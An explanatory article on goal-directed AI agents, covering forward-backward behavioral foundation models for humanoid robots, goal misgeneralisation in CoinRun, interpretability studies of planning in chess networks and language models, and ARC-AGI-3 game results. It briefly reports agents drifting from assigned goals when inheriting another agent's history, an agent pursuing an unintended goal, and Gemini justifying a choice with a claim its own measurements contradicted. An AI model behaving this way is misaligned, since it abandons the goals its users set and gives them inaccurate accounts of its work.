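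Two policies aren't enough for every reward, though. If only the middle room gives a point, both policies have a value of 0 from the middle room, while repeatedly stepping out and coming back has a value of ½ + ⅛ + … = ⅔. The agent therefore needs visit counts for the policy that suits each reward. Even three rooms allow eight fixed policies, and a robot has far too many to list.

### From a reward to a vector to a policy

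Touati and Ollivier's *forward-backward representation* compresses all these tables into two neural networks. Each possible task has a code z, a list of d numbers. The forward network F takes a state, an action and z, and describes the future that follows if the agent acts on z from then on. The backward network B takes a state and describes how it can be reached. Each network outputs a list of d numbers. The dot product of two such lists is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The method has three steps.

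1. **Training.** Adjust F and B until F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′) matches the successor measure, meaning the discounted visits to s′ after taking action a in state s. Here ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data.
2. **Turning the reward into z.** Average r(s) × B(s) over states from the training data, where r(s) is the reward in state s.
3. **Acting.** In each state, take the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

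The last step works because an action's value is the sum of visits times rewards. Replacing the visits with the expression from the training step turns that sum into F(s, a, z) · z. The agent therefore always picks the action with the highest value, assuming it follows the same policy afterwards. It is a standard result in reinforcement learning that a policy is optimal if it makes the best choice everywhere by its own value estimates.

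In the three rooms, z can be the list of points. If the rooms are equally common in the data, B can give each room a 3 in its own place and zeros elsewhere, and the average is then (0, 0, 1) for one prize and (2, 0, 3) for two. Suppose the agent is in the middle room. With two prizes, going right gives F = (0, 0, 2), and its dot product with z is 6. Going left gives F = (2, 0, 0) and a value of 4, because the best policy would then stay in the left room. With one prize, going left gives F = (1, ½, ½) and a value of ½, because the agent would turn around and head for the prize. F needs z as an input because the same first step leads to different futures depending on where the prizes are.

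Training needs no rewards. The procedure picks random values of z, which amounts to training for random rewards, and learns from every observed move. Touati and Ollivier proved that if training is perfect, the resulting policy is optimal for any bounded reward function. If training is imperfect, performance falls by an amount at most proportional to the error in F and B. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) explains that an earlier approach, *successor features*, starts with a list of features and covers only rewards that are weighted sums of them. Reaching any point in a continuous space would take infinitely many features with this approach.

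Goals also become easy to combine. To make the agent reach a state g, the user sets z = B(g). To make it avoid a state h on the way, the user subtracts a multiple of B(h). Touati and Ollivier's agents did this in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in Ms. Pac-Man, and they could also head for the nearer of two targets. On ordinary navigation, the best versions matched algorithms trained specifically to reach positions. In Ms. Pac-Man, a z of about 100 numbers was enough to navigate from the screen image. A shorter z blurs the reward, and with 25 numbers in a simple maze, the agent often stopped next to its goal.

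### Almost any reward, for one body

A random move rarely ends an attempt at a maze, but it can make a humanoid body fall over. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to a simulated human body with 23 moving parts. The resulting model, Meta Motivo, is a *behavioral foundation model*, the paper's term for any model that learns one body's movements in advance and then takes tasks as prompts. Unguided training on such a body tends to produce a few useless policies, so Tirinzoni and colleagues also rewarded the model for moving like the people in 29 hours of motion-capture recordings.

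They tested it on 45 reward functions, 50 poses and 990 recorded motions that it had not trained on. It earned 61% as much reward as a standard algorithm that they retrained from scratch for every reward function. It reached the target pose 48% of the time, compared with 98% for the retrained algorithm, and it followed 83% of the unseen motions. Across all categories, it averaged 73.4% of the best specialised results. A larger version, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, earned 72% as much reward as the retrained algorithm and reached the target pose 66% of the time.

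Meta Motivo trades some reward for speed. It needs about 12 seconds to score its stored states, calculate z and carry out a 300-step task, while a planning method with a perfect simulator took at least 30 minutes to earn about 18% more reward. Reward also doesn't measure everything a user wants. Fifty human judges found Meta Motivo about as successful as the retrained algorithm on the reward tasks, and judged its movements more human-like in 83% of cases. The reward functions didn't specify human-like movement, which the model learned from the motion data.

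*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a real robot, the 29-joint Unitree G1. Using a single policy trained in simulation, the robot walked at requested speeds, raised its arms, crouched, copied dances and got up after the researchers dragged it to the ground. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. The tests on the real robot were qualitative and covered a few selected tasks, so they show that the method works on hardware but not how often it succeeds. In simulation, the version for the real robot did 26% worse on reward tasks than an idealised version with full information about its own state, but only 2% worse at following motions.

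Li and colleagues attached a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and had it try to stand on one leg. When the network received the usual code, z, the robot lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. They then searched for a better z in simulation without changing the network, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. The network could already do the task, but the standard formula for z hadn't produced the code for it.

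The same problem affects many other tasks. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) studied models that calculate z by fitting the reward as closely as possible on average. When only a few states earn a high reward, such a fit can be accurate for most states but wrong about those few. Their method instead widens the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states, and takes about a second. Without changing the networks, it improved performance on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks and raised average success on a set of simulated navigation and object-handling tasks from 40.8% to 44.8%. Success at handling two cubes stayed near zero, at 3.1%, so not every failure comes from a badly chosen z.

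### What "any reward" leaves out

The guarantee of optimal behaviour for any reward assumes that z is long enough. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least one number for every combination of state and action, which means infinitely many for a robot moving through continuous space. Any shorter representation gives arbitrarily wrong value estimates for some reward functions. Touati and Ollivier had acknowledged that a short z loses information, but this result rules out a guarantee that covers every reward. The rewards it handles badly may not be ones people care about, though, and the humanoid results suggest that a short z still works for many useful rewards.

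Training can also fail to settle, because F depends on the policy and the policy depends on F. In an environment with three states, Zheng and colleagues trained the standard method for 100,000 steps, and its error in predicting visits levelled off at about 0.04. They also tried a simpler version that learns the visits of one fixed policy and improves on it once, much like choosing between rows in the three-room table. Its errors fell below 0.000001, but it was predicting an easier quantity. It also had the higher average score in eight of ten larger test domains, though several differences were small.

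A change of body is a bigger obstacle than a change of reward. A model like BFM-Zero takes more than 100 GPU-hours to train, and a second robot's codes have no relation to the first's. In *CrossBFM*, Do, Phuong and colleagues (2026) transferred BFM-Zero's codes to three other humanoids by showing every robot the same human motions. The shared codes took under an hour of GPU time and control took about ten more, but each robot still needed its own trained policy. They also tested the network that assigns the codes on robots left out of its training, one at a time. It closed 89% and 56% of the gap between random and fully trained codes for two robots with similar builds, and 13% for one with a different build.

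Changes in the environment also cause problems. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) used the forward-backward method to train a model on mazes with doors in different places. The model averaged the possible futures, so its policy was poor in every layout, including those it had trained on. Adding a network that infers the current conditions from a short recording of movement as much as doubled the reward in new layouts and under changed physics.

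The user also has to know the reward function, or at least have examples of states with their rewards. The standard zero-shot setting does not include searching for rewards by trial and error. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) proposes letting the model explore by trying different codes and favouring those that yield more reward.

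These models can't pursue many everyday goals. Meta Motivo senses only its own body, so it can't find its way through a building or pick up a cup. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, instead learn from human demonstrations how to handle objects. A reward function can express "keep your hand one metre above the ground" in a line of code, but for "tidy the kitchen" it would have to score every possible state of a kitchen.

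### When the skill carries over but the goal does not

A system can also keep its skills in a new setting while pursuing something other than its designers intended. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was the only source of reward and was always at the far right. When the coin was then placed at random, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

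The reward was correct throughout training, but "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" produced the same score on every training level. A test that measured only running and jumping would not have revealed the problem.

More varied training reduces the problem. The more often the researchers placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ignored it. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained only with the coin at the right learned to pursue the coin when it continued learning in the new levels without rewards. Seeing the coin and the wall in different places can therefore help even when nobody tells the agent which one is the goal.

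Taking the goal as an input doesn't solve this by itself. The forward-backward method calculates z from rewards on states in its training data. If the coin is next to the wall in all of those states, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the wall have the same value in each state, so they produce the same z and the same behaviour.

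## How does a language model turn a written goal into actions?

The humanoid controllers described above need a reward function, and nobody can write one for tidying a kitchen. A language model agent takes its goal as a sentence instead. To make a model act on that sentence, developers pretrain it on text, train it to follow instructions, reward it for completing tasks, and put it in a harness that carries out the actions it writes.

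### Training a text predictor to follow goals

In pretraining, the model learns to predict text that includes recipes, complaints about late deliveries and code that controls web browsers. Predicting it well takes a lot of knowledge about what people want and how they get it.

The resulting model has no goal of its own beyond continuing the text. *FAQ*, an essay on "goal-agnostic" systems, gives the example of a conversation in which Alice complains that her professor won't allow her laser gun in the science fair, and Bob sympathises. A pretrained model will probably add another plausible remark about the laser gun, but nothing in its training rewards it for getting the gun into the fair. If the text is a record of a strong player's chess game, the most likely continuation is a strong move. The model then works towards checkmate, but only because strong moves are likely to come next in that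 text.

This flexibility makes a purely pretrained model unreliable as an agent. Given "Get these groceries to my door by six", it might write "Pick up the dry cleaning", because the request looks like a line from a to-do list. Developers address this with instruction training, in which they train the model on requests paired with good responses, then reward the responses that human or automated judges prefer, until the model treats the prompt as something to carry out. The same training can introduce competing aims. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with any goal that requires patience.

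Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. This rewards habits that rarely appear in finished documents, such as rereading an error message and trying a different fix.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) suggests that training a model on its own attempts might also matter because it puts more pressure on the model to plan. During pretraining, the model predicts each word from the correct earlier words, even if it would have chosen worse ones itself. When it learns from its own attempts, a bad early choice can spoil everything that follows. The paper does not test this hypothesis.

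### One task, step by step

After training, the model still only produces text. The harness sends it the goal, a list of possible actions and the current state. The harness then looks for an action in the model's reply, carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so the growing text serves as the agent's memory of the task.

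Everitt and colleagues published a complete run by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The goal was again to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, this time chosen from four (a, b, c and d). Each measurement of a block's height had a random error, typically about a tenth of that height.

The model first wrote that it should measure every block to find the two tallest. It requested the height of block a, received a reading of 9.68 cm, and then measured b, c and d. It wrote that d and a seemed to be tallest and that it would measure them again to be sure. After three more readings of each, it picked up d and stacked it on a. The run took 12 actions and produced a tower of 19.07 cm, the tallest possible.

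| Block | Readings in order (cm) | Average (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 9.68, 7.08, 10.20, 9.82 | 9.2 |
| b | 7.92 | 7.9 |
| c | 8.15 | 8.2 |
| d | 10.43, 8.89, 8.22, 10.44 | 9.5 |

Nobody had programmed this sequence. The model derived a subgoal (find the tallest blocks) from the goal and responded to noisy readings by taking more. But the extra measurements would have been more useful on blocks b and c. After two readings, a averaged 8.38 cm, barely more than the single reading for c, and the model never measured c again. It justified its final choice by writing that d was "consistently taller than a", although the third pair of readings showed the opposite, and which of the two is taller makes no difference to the tower. The model reached the goal partly by luck, which can't be seen from its perfect score.

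### How much of the agency is in the loop?

Max H observed in *Steering systems* that training GPT-4 took hundreds of engineers and millions of dollars, while a single developer could turn it into an agent with a short script. Although most of the effort went into the model, most of the agency came from the "glue code" that connected the parts. Max H warned that someone could therefore assemble harmless components into a powerful steering system with very little work, and that swapping in a better component could suddenly make that system much stronger.

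The remark is right about what the loop makes possible, since a model can't measure a block or order groceries without it. But a basic loop is a tiny piece of software compared with the model, and the remark is misleading if it suggests that the loop supplies the skill of pursuing a goal. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models in the same simple loop. Some used their abilities much more fully than others, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Because the loop was identical, these differences must come from the models.

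Training models directly as agents has further reduced their reliance on the surrounding code, or harness. Scripts from 2023 typically prompted the model to make a plan, check its work and try again after a failure. Developers now use rewards to train models to do these things unprompted. The harness can still make a large difference, as it does to scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

### The case for a general planner

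A model that accepts almost any goal might contain a single planning procedure that takes the goal as input, or thousands of separate skills that the prompt selects from. A single planner should be able to handle goals unlike any in training, whereas a collection of skills would do well only on goals that some combination of them fits.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made the best-known argument for a planner in *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022). He defined general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that scores well on it. Such a process can narrow the options step by step instead of listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. For example, someone with a full calendar who needs groceries first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near wherever they will be, then remembers that frozen food means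 going straight home. Each step rules out a huge number of plans without examining any of them.

Wentworth's argument that training will produce such a process goes roughly as follows.

1. Training favours compact solutions. If a solution needs fewer of the network's parameters, the others can vary freely, so there are more ways for training to arrive at it.
2. A system that faces varied problems needs to perform well on all of them, and a few general parts take up less room than many specialised ones.
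3. Search works well when it can call itself on smaller problems. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can look for a route to Sacramento on the way. This favours a search that accepts any destination over one with Seattle built in.

Efficient search also needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look, and these tend to be specialised. Wentworth gave two replies. First, a planner can generate heuristics by temporarily ignoring constraints. Without its walls, a maze has an obvious shortest path, and the length of that path is a useful guide for solving the maze with its walls. Second, many heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with little free time benefits from checking their calendar first, whether they are planning a workout or a holiday.

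In the comments, Ivan Vendrov disputed the first step, arguing that standard training favours networks with small weights rather than networks with short descriptions. If large models contained compact solutions, Vendrov argued, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Vendrov still found search inside trained networks more likely than before because of the point about generating heuristics.

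### "Retarget the search"

In an earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposed using such a planner to make AI safe. Researchers would find the AI's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. They would then find the AI's search process and rewire it to make that concept its goal. The proposal assumes that the AI has a usable internal version of the concept and contains a search process with a replaceable goal. If it worked, the model would resemble Max H's design, in which one component holds the goal and the rest stays the same when the goal changes.

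Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that models contain such a search. Even if a model compares many plans, most of the work may go into producing them, and the part that produces them may be tuned to the old goal. Another commenter said that the search in Stockfish, a chess engine, could be given a goal like having as many pawns as possible, but its heuristics would be useless for that goal. The example of the knight on f5 shows the same problem.

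Wentworth replied that a search that can call itself on subgoals must already accept new goals, and that researchers would need to change only the outermost one. Shah accepted that a trained program could have this structure but still expected systems to be tuned mainly to their training domains, with search playing a minor part. Wentworth thought that people have a retargetable search but act on stored solutions most of the time. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of a system's competence depends on the search, which an argument about compactness can't settle.

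### Look-ahead in game-playing networks

Chess offers the clearest evidence that networks can learn to look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the part of Leela Chess Zero that suggests moves. They switched off the engine's external search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. It still reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess. For their tests, they used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not.

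In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original position. When they did this for the square where the third move lands, the average effect at its strongest was enough to cut a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. The most sensitive of the squares with no special role had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds. In positions where the network found a single best line, they could also read the best move two turns ahead from the activations with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended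 the result to up to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network considers several lines of play.

Even in a network with one goal and one domain, look-ahead does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same network would have chosen at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were all present, but the last layers favoured safe moves over sacrifices, which is usually sensible. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

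In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues found that an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, planned its moves. The agent's designers had not given it a world model or a search procedure, but the researchers could predict from its activations where it would walk and which way it would push each box. Editing those activations changed what it did.

These results show that training can produce planning, but each network plans for the goal it was trained on. A 2023 experiment by Ulisse Mini and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a network can be redirected to a new goal. They studied a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze, and identified eleven channels, or groups of activations, that tracked the cheese's position. Editing these channels gave them partial control over where in the maze the network went. The network also tended to head for the top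 right corner, where the cheese had been during training, so it had no single goal to replace.

### Planning inside language models

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku planned ahead when writing verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It represented "rabbit" internally before it wrote the second line. When the researchers changed that representation, the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

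Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word caused it both to write that word later and to write earlier words that fit it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if the word after it will be "accountant". The two smallest models always predicted "a". The largest correctly predicted "an" more than 80% of the time, and switching off its internal features for the planned word reduced its accuracy.

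The same models planned much less in verse. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time, and changing its representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme it produced in the next. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme did not make that rhyme any easier to reach, so the model was aiming for a sound without choosing earlier words that led to it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning develops "piecemeal". A model learns it first for the tasks that matter most in training, and uses different mechanisms for different tasks.

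Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested rhyming across three model families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The other models hardly ever did, because they still relied on the last word of the first line. A researcher who had only read the activations would have concluded that all three families were using a plan, when only one model was.

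Having a model navigate towards a goal is a closer test of how it turns goals into actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B move through small grid mazes one step at a time. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. This network usually located the agent and the goal to within two squares, but lost much of the detail about walls.

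The researchers also tried to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. They predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5% using activations from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The first five moves together were much harder to predict (7.3% at best), and the activations from before the reasoning predicted them better. The model seems to start with a rough plan of the route and then focus on the next move.

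In a preliminary test, Arghal and colleagues tried to change the agent's behaviour by inserting activations from a maze where the goal or the agent was in a different place. Editing a single layer had no effect at the positions they tried. The agent's choices changed only when they edited every layer at once, either at the words describing the maze or just before the chosen action. They therefore didn't locate a separate place where the model stores the goal, if one exists.

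So far the evidence favours a collection of partly separate planning skills over one general planner, at least in small and medium-sized models. It is less informative about the strongest agents, because planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 models and outside researchers cannot examine the activations of the leading labs' closed models. Most of these experiments also looked for plans that the model never writes down, whereas an agent can write out subgoals, compare options and revise them over many steps. Changing the sentence at the top of the prompt redirects that written process without editing the network. The retargetable search that Wentworth hoped to find inside the model may therefore exist partly in the text the model produces.

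### How much of its ability does an agent use?

An agent can plan competently and still not use its full abilities. Everitt and colleagues measured what share of its abilities a model applies to a given goal. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell short in another run, where it had to build two towers of roughly equal height from five blocks. It measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then built the towers without taking any more. The towers were not the best possible.

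The Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the same subtasks one at a time in a single conversation than when they managed the whole task themselves. Long text was therefore not the main cause of their lost performance. A harness that divides up the work could recover some of that performance. Encouragement had a smaller effect. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouraged model still fell well short of its full ability.

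The shortfall also depended on the kind of task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used nearly all of their ability when they had to work out an arrangement and build it, even though the software replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. They seemed to fall slightly short of their ability when they had to gather information first. GPT-4o almost perfectly built the towers it was asked to build, but did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement.

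Arghal and colleagues found a different weakness. Objects that look like goals can attract an agent even when they are useless. When a locked door blocked the way, GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key 17% of the time, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model has learned from games that keys mean progress, and that the prompt doesn't fully override this association.

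Some of an agent's wrong moves may also be reasonable given how it represents its surroundings. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the maze that Arghal and colleagues reconstructed from the model's activations. That figure probably somewhat overstates how often the wrong moves were reasonable, because the agent's moves overall fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed one.

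Over longer tasks, an agent can also drift from its goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes tests in which agents managed a fictional hedge fund and had to maximise its profits. Recent models kept to that goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. One might expect this because a model receives both its goal and its history as text, and a long record of another agent pursuing the wrong goal can outweigh a single sentence stating the assigned one.

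An agent sometimes has to change its goal because the user has changed their mind. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports that agents with high success rates can still adapt slowly or repeat work needlessly when the objective changes partway through a conversation. Researchers have proposed several measures of goal drift, but the review found no standard way to distinguish an agent that correctly reorders its priorities after new intelligence arrives from one that acts on a misreading of its orders.

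## Can current systems work out and reach goals in games they have never seen?

The agents described so far received their goals in words, such as building the tallest tower. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games released in March 2026, agents receive only the instruction to win and must discover by playing what each control does and what counts as winning. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, one model could complete nearly every level of games it had never seen, usually in fewer actions than the median person, but only when the surrounding software preserved its earlier reasoning.

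### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, set up its own studio to make the games described in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player has up to five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. A level ends when the player meets its win condition. No text explains the controls or the win condition, but the first level is easy and introduces the controls. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a paint container the right way and then dip it to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner.

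The games avoid letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as flowers or keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist and collide and that some pursue goals. The designers also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. They aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they tolerated some luck on the opening levels.

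Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps another 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, whose developers agree not to retain the data, and 55 fully private games for its annual competition. The hidden games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, so a developer can't prepare for them just by studying the public set.

### How people did

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They had 90-minute sessions with a soft limit of 20 minutes per game, and earned $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they finished. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it.

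ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarized the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that at least two people finished each game, and a typical person does much worse. In the data accompanying ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35.

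### The action-efficiency score

The score measures action efficiency, level by level:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the agent took, and *h* is the human baseline, the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. If five people completed a level in 14, 16, 20, 26 and 40 actions, the baseline is 20.

| Agent's actions | h / a | Level score |
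|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Unfinished after 100 | – | 0% |

The table stops at 100 because ARC Prize ends a level once the agent has used five times the baseline number of actions. Since the ratio is squared, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit.

Until April 2026 the baseline was the second-best player, who took 16 actions in this example. The agent with 25 actions would have scored 41% instead of 64%. ARC Prize changed the baseline after finding at least one level in which an unlucky early choice put the minimum number of actions out of reach. It also raised the cap on a level from 100% to 115%, so that efficient play on some levels could make up for one poor level. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. (The formula as printed caps the ratio before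 squaring it, which would allow a level score of 132%, while the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum.)

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. Playing those three levels faster can't raise that score. The final score is the average over all games.

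Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can write thousands of words of reasoning before each move without losing any credit.

### From under 1% to 100%

The best entry in a 2025 preview competition with three hidden games scored 12.58%. It trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had seen. Both explored as widely as they could and relied on chance to reach a win, so they could play without knowing the goal but only weakly directed their actions towards it.

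At first, language models scored even lower. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models, at 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it because ARC Prize had begun testing models in two ways. The *standard harness* is a minimal interface, the same for every developer, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* harness also uses the developer's methods for preserving the model's hidden reasoning and summarising long conversations.

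ARC Prize announced its latest results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness and that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% with an adapter.

| Model | Release (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
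| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* list, which has no information on the harness used. The list's figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match those models' adapter scores, so the 97.7% is probably an adapter score too.

The same list shows that models have acquired this ability unevenly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, scores 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3 but 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of still images. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1. These models are evidently much better at inferring a rule from examples chosen for them than at finding out which examples they need.

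Special preparation can compensate for a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 competition that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a single graphics processor and no internet access. It used the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a coding agent, which tried a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Nobody trained the model on the test games, but Frieder built the system for this competition, so the system's score is weaker evidence of generality than the same score from an unprepared model. The research group Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

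### How earlier models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The analysts wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model learned what a control did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth action that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two into a plan to copy the pattern in the corner.

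Both models also mistook the games for ones from their training. GPT-5.5 thought ls20, a game about key combinations, was Breakout, and spent its actions testing controls that only Breakout would have. Across the runs, the models also named Tetris, Frogger, Pong, Sokoban and several others. They acted on these resemblances before checking them, although knowledge of other games should help a player form hypotheses.

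Some successes were also misleading. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but it kept clicking on targets to "fill" them. The wrong theory had worked as well on the first level as the right one would have, much as running to the right-hand wall earned an agent the reward in CoinRun's training levels.

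Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory of how a game worked and kept to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In the game ar25, where movements are mirrored, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect, then went back to guessing that the game might be Tetris or Tower of Hanoi.

Part of GPT-5.5's indecision may have come from how it was tested. ARC Prize had to use a special mode to get the model to explain its thinking, so the explanations are not from the runs that produced its score. OpenAI also found later that the test harness deleted its models' private reasoning after every action. Without that reasoning, a model has to interpret the game afresh each turn and will keep reconsidering questions it has already answered.

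### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

Astra wrote much better notes, in a notation it invented while playing. In s5i5, a game with coloured parts that change length, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Other notes recorded which cell to click for each operation, or the turn number and the player's position, direction and what it was carrying. The notes therefore contained a small world model as well as a record of events, and Astra could use this model to work out the result of several moves before making any.

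The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra in July, before Astra did, and formulated its own equations for reflections. Opus 5 also solved five games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize singled out Astra's notes for being precise and compact.

In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Opus 4.7 had not made this comparison in ka59, where a failed prediction on the second level could have shown that its theory was wrong.

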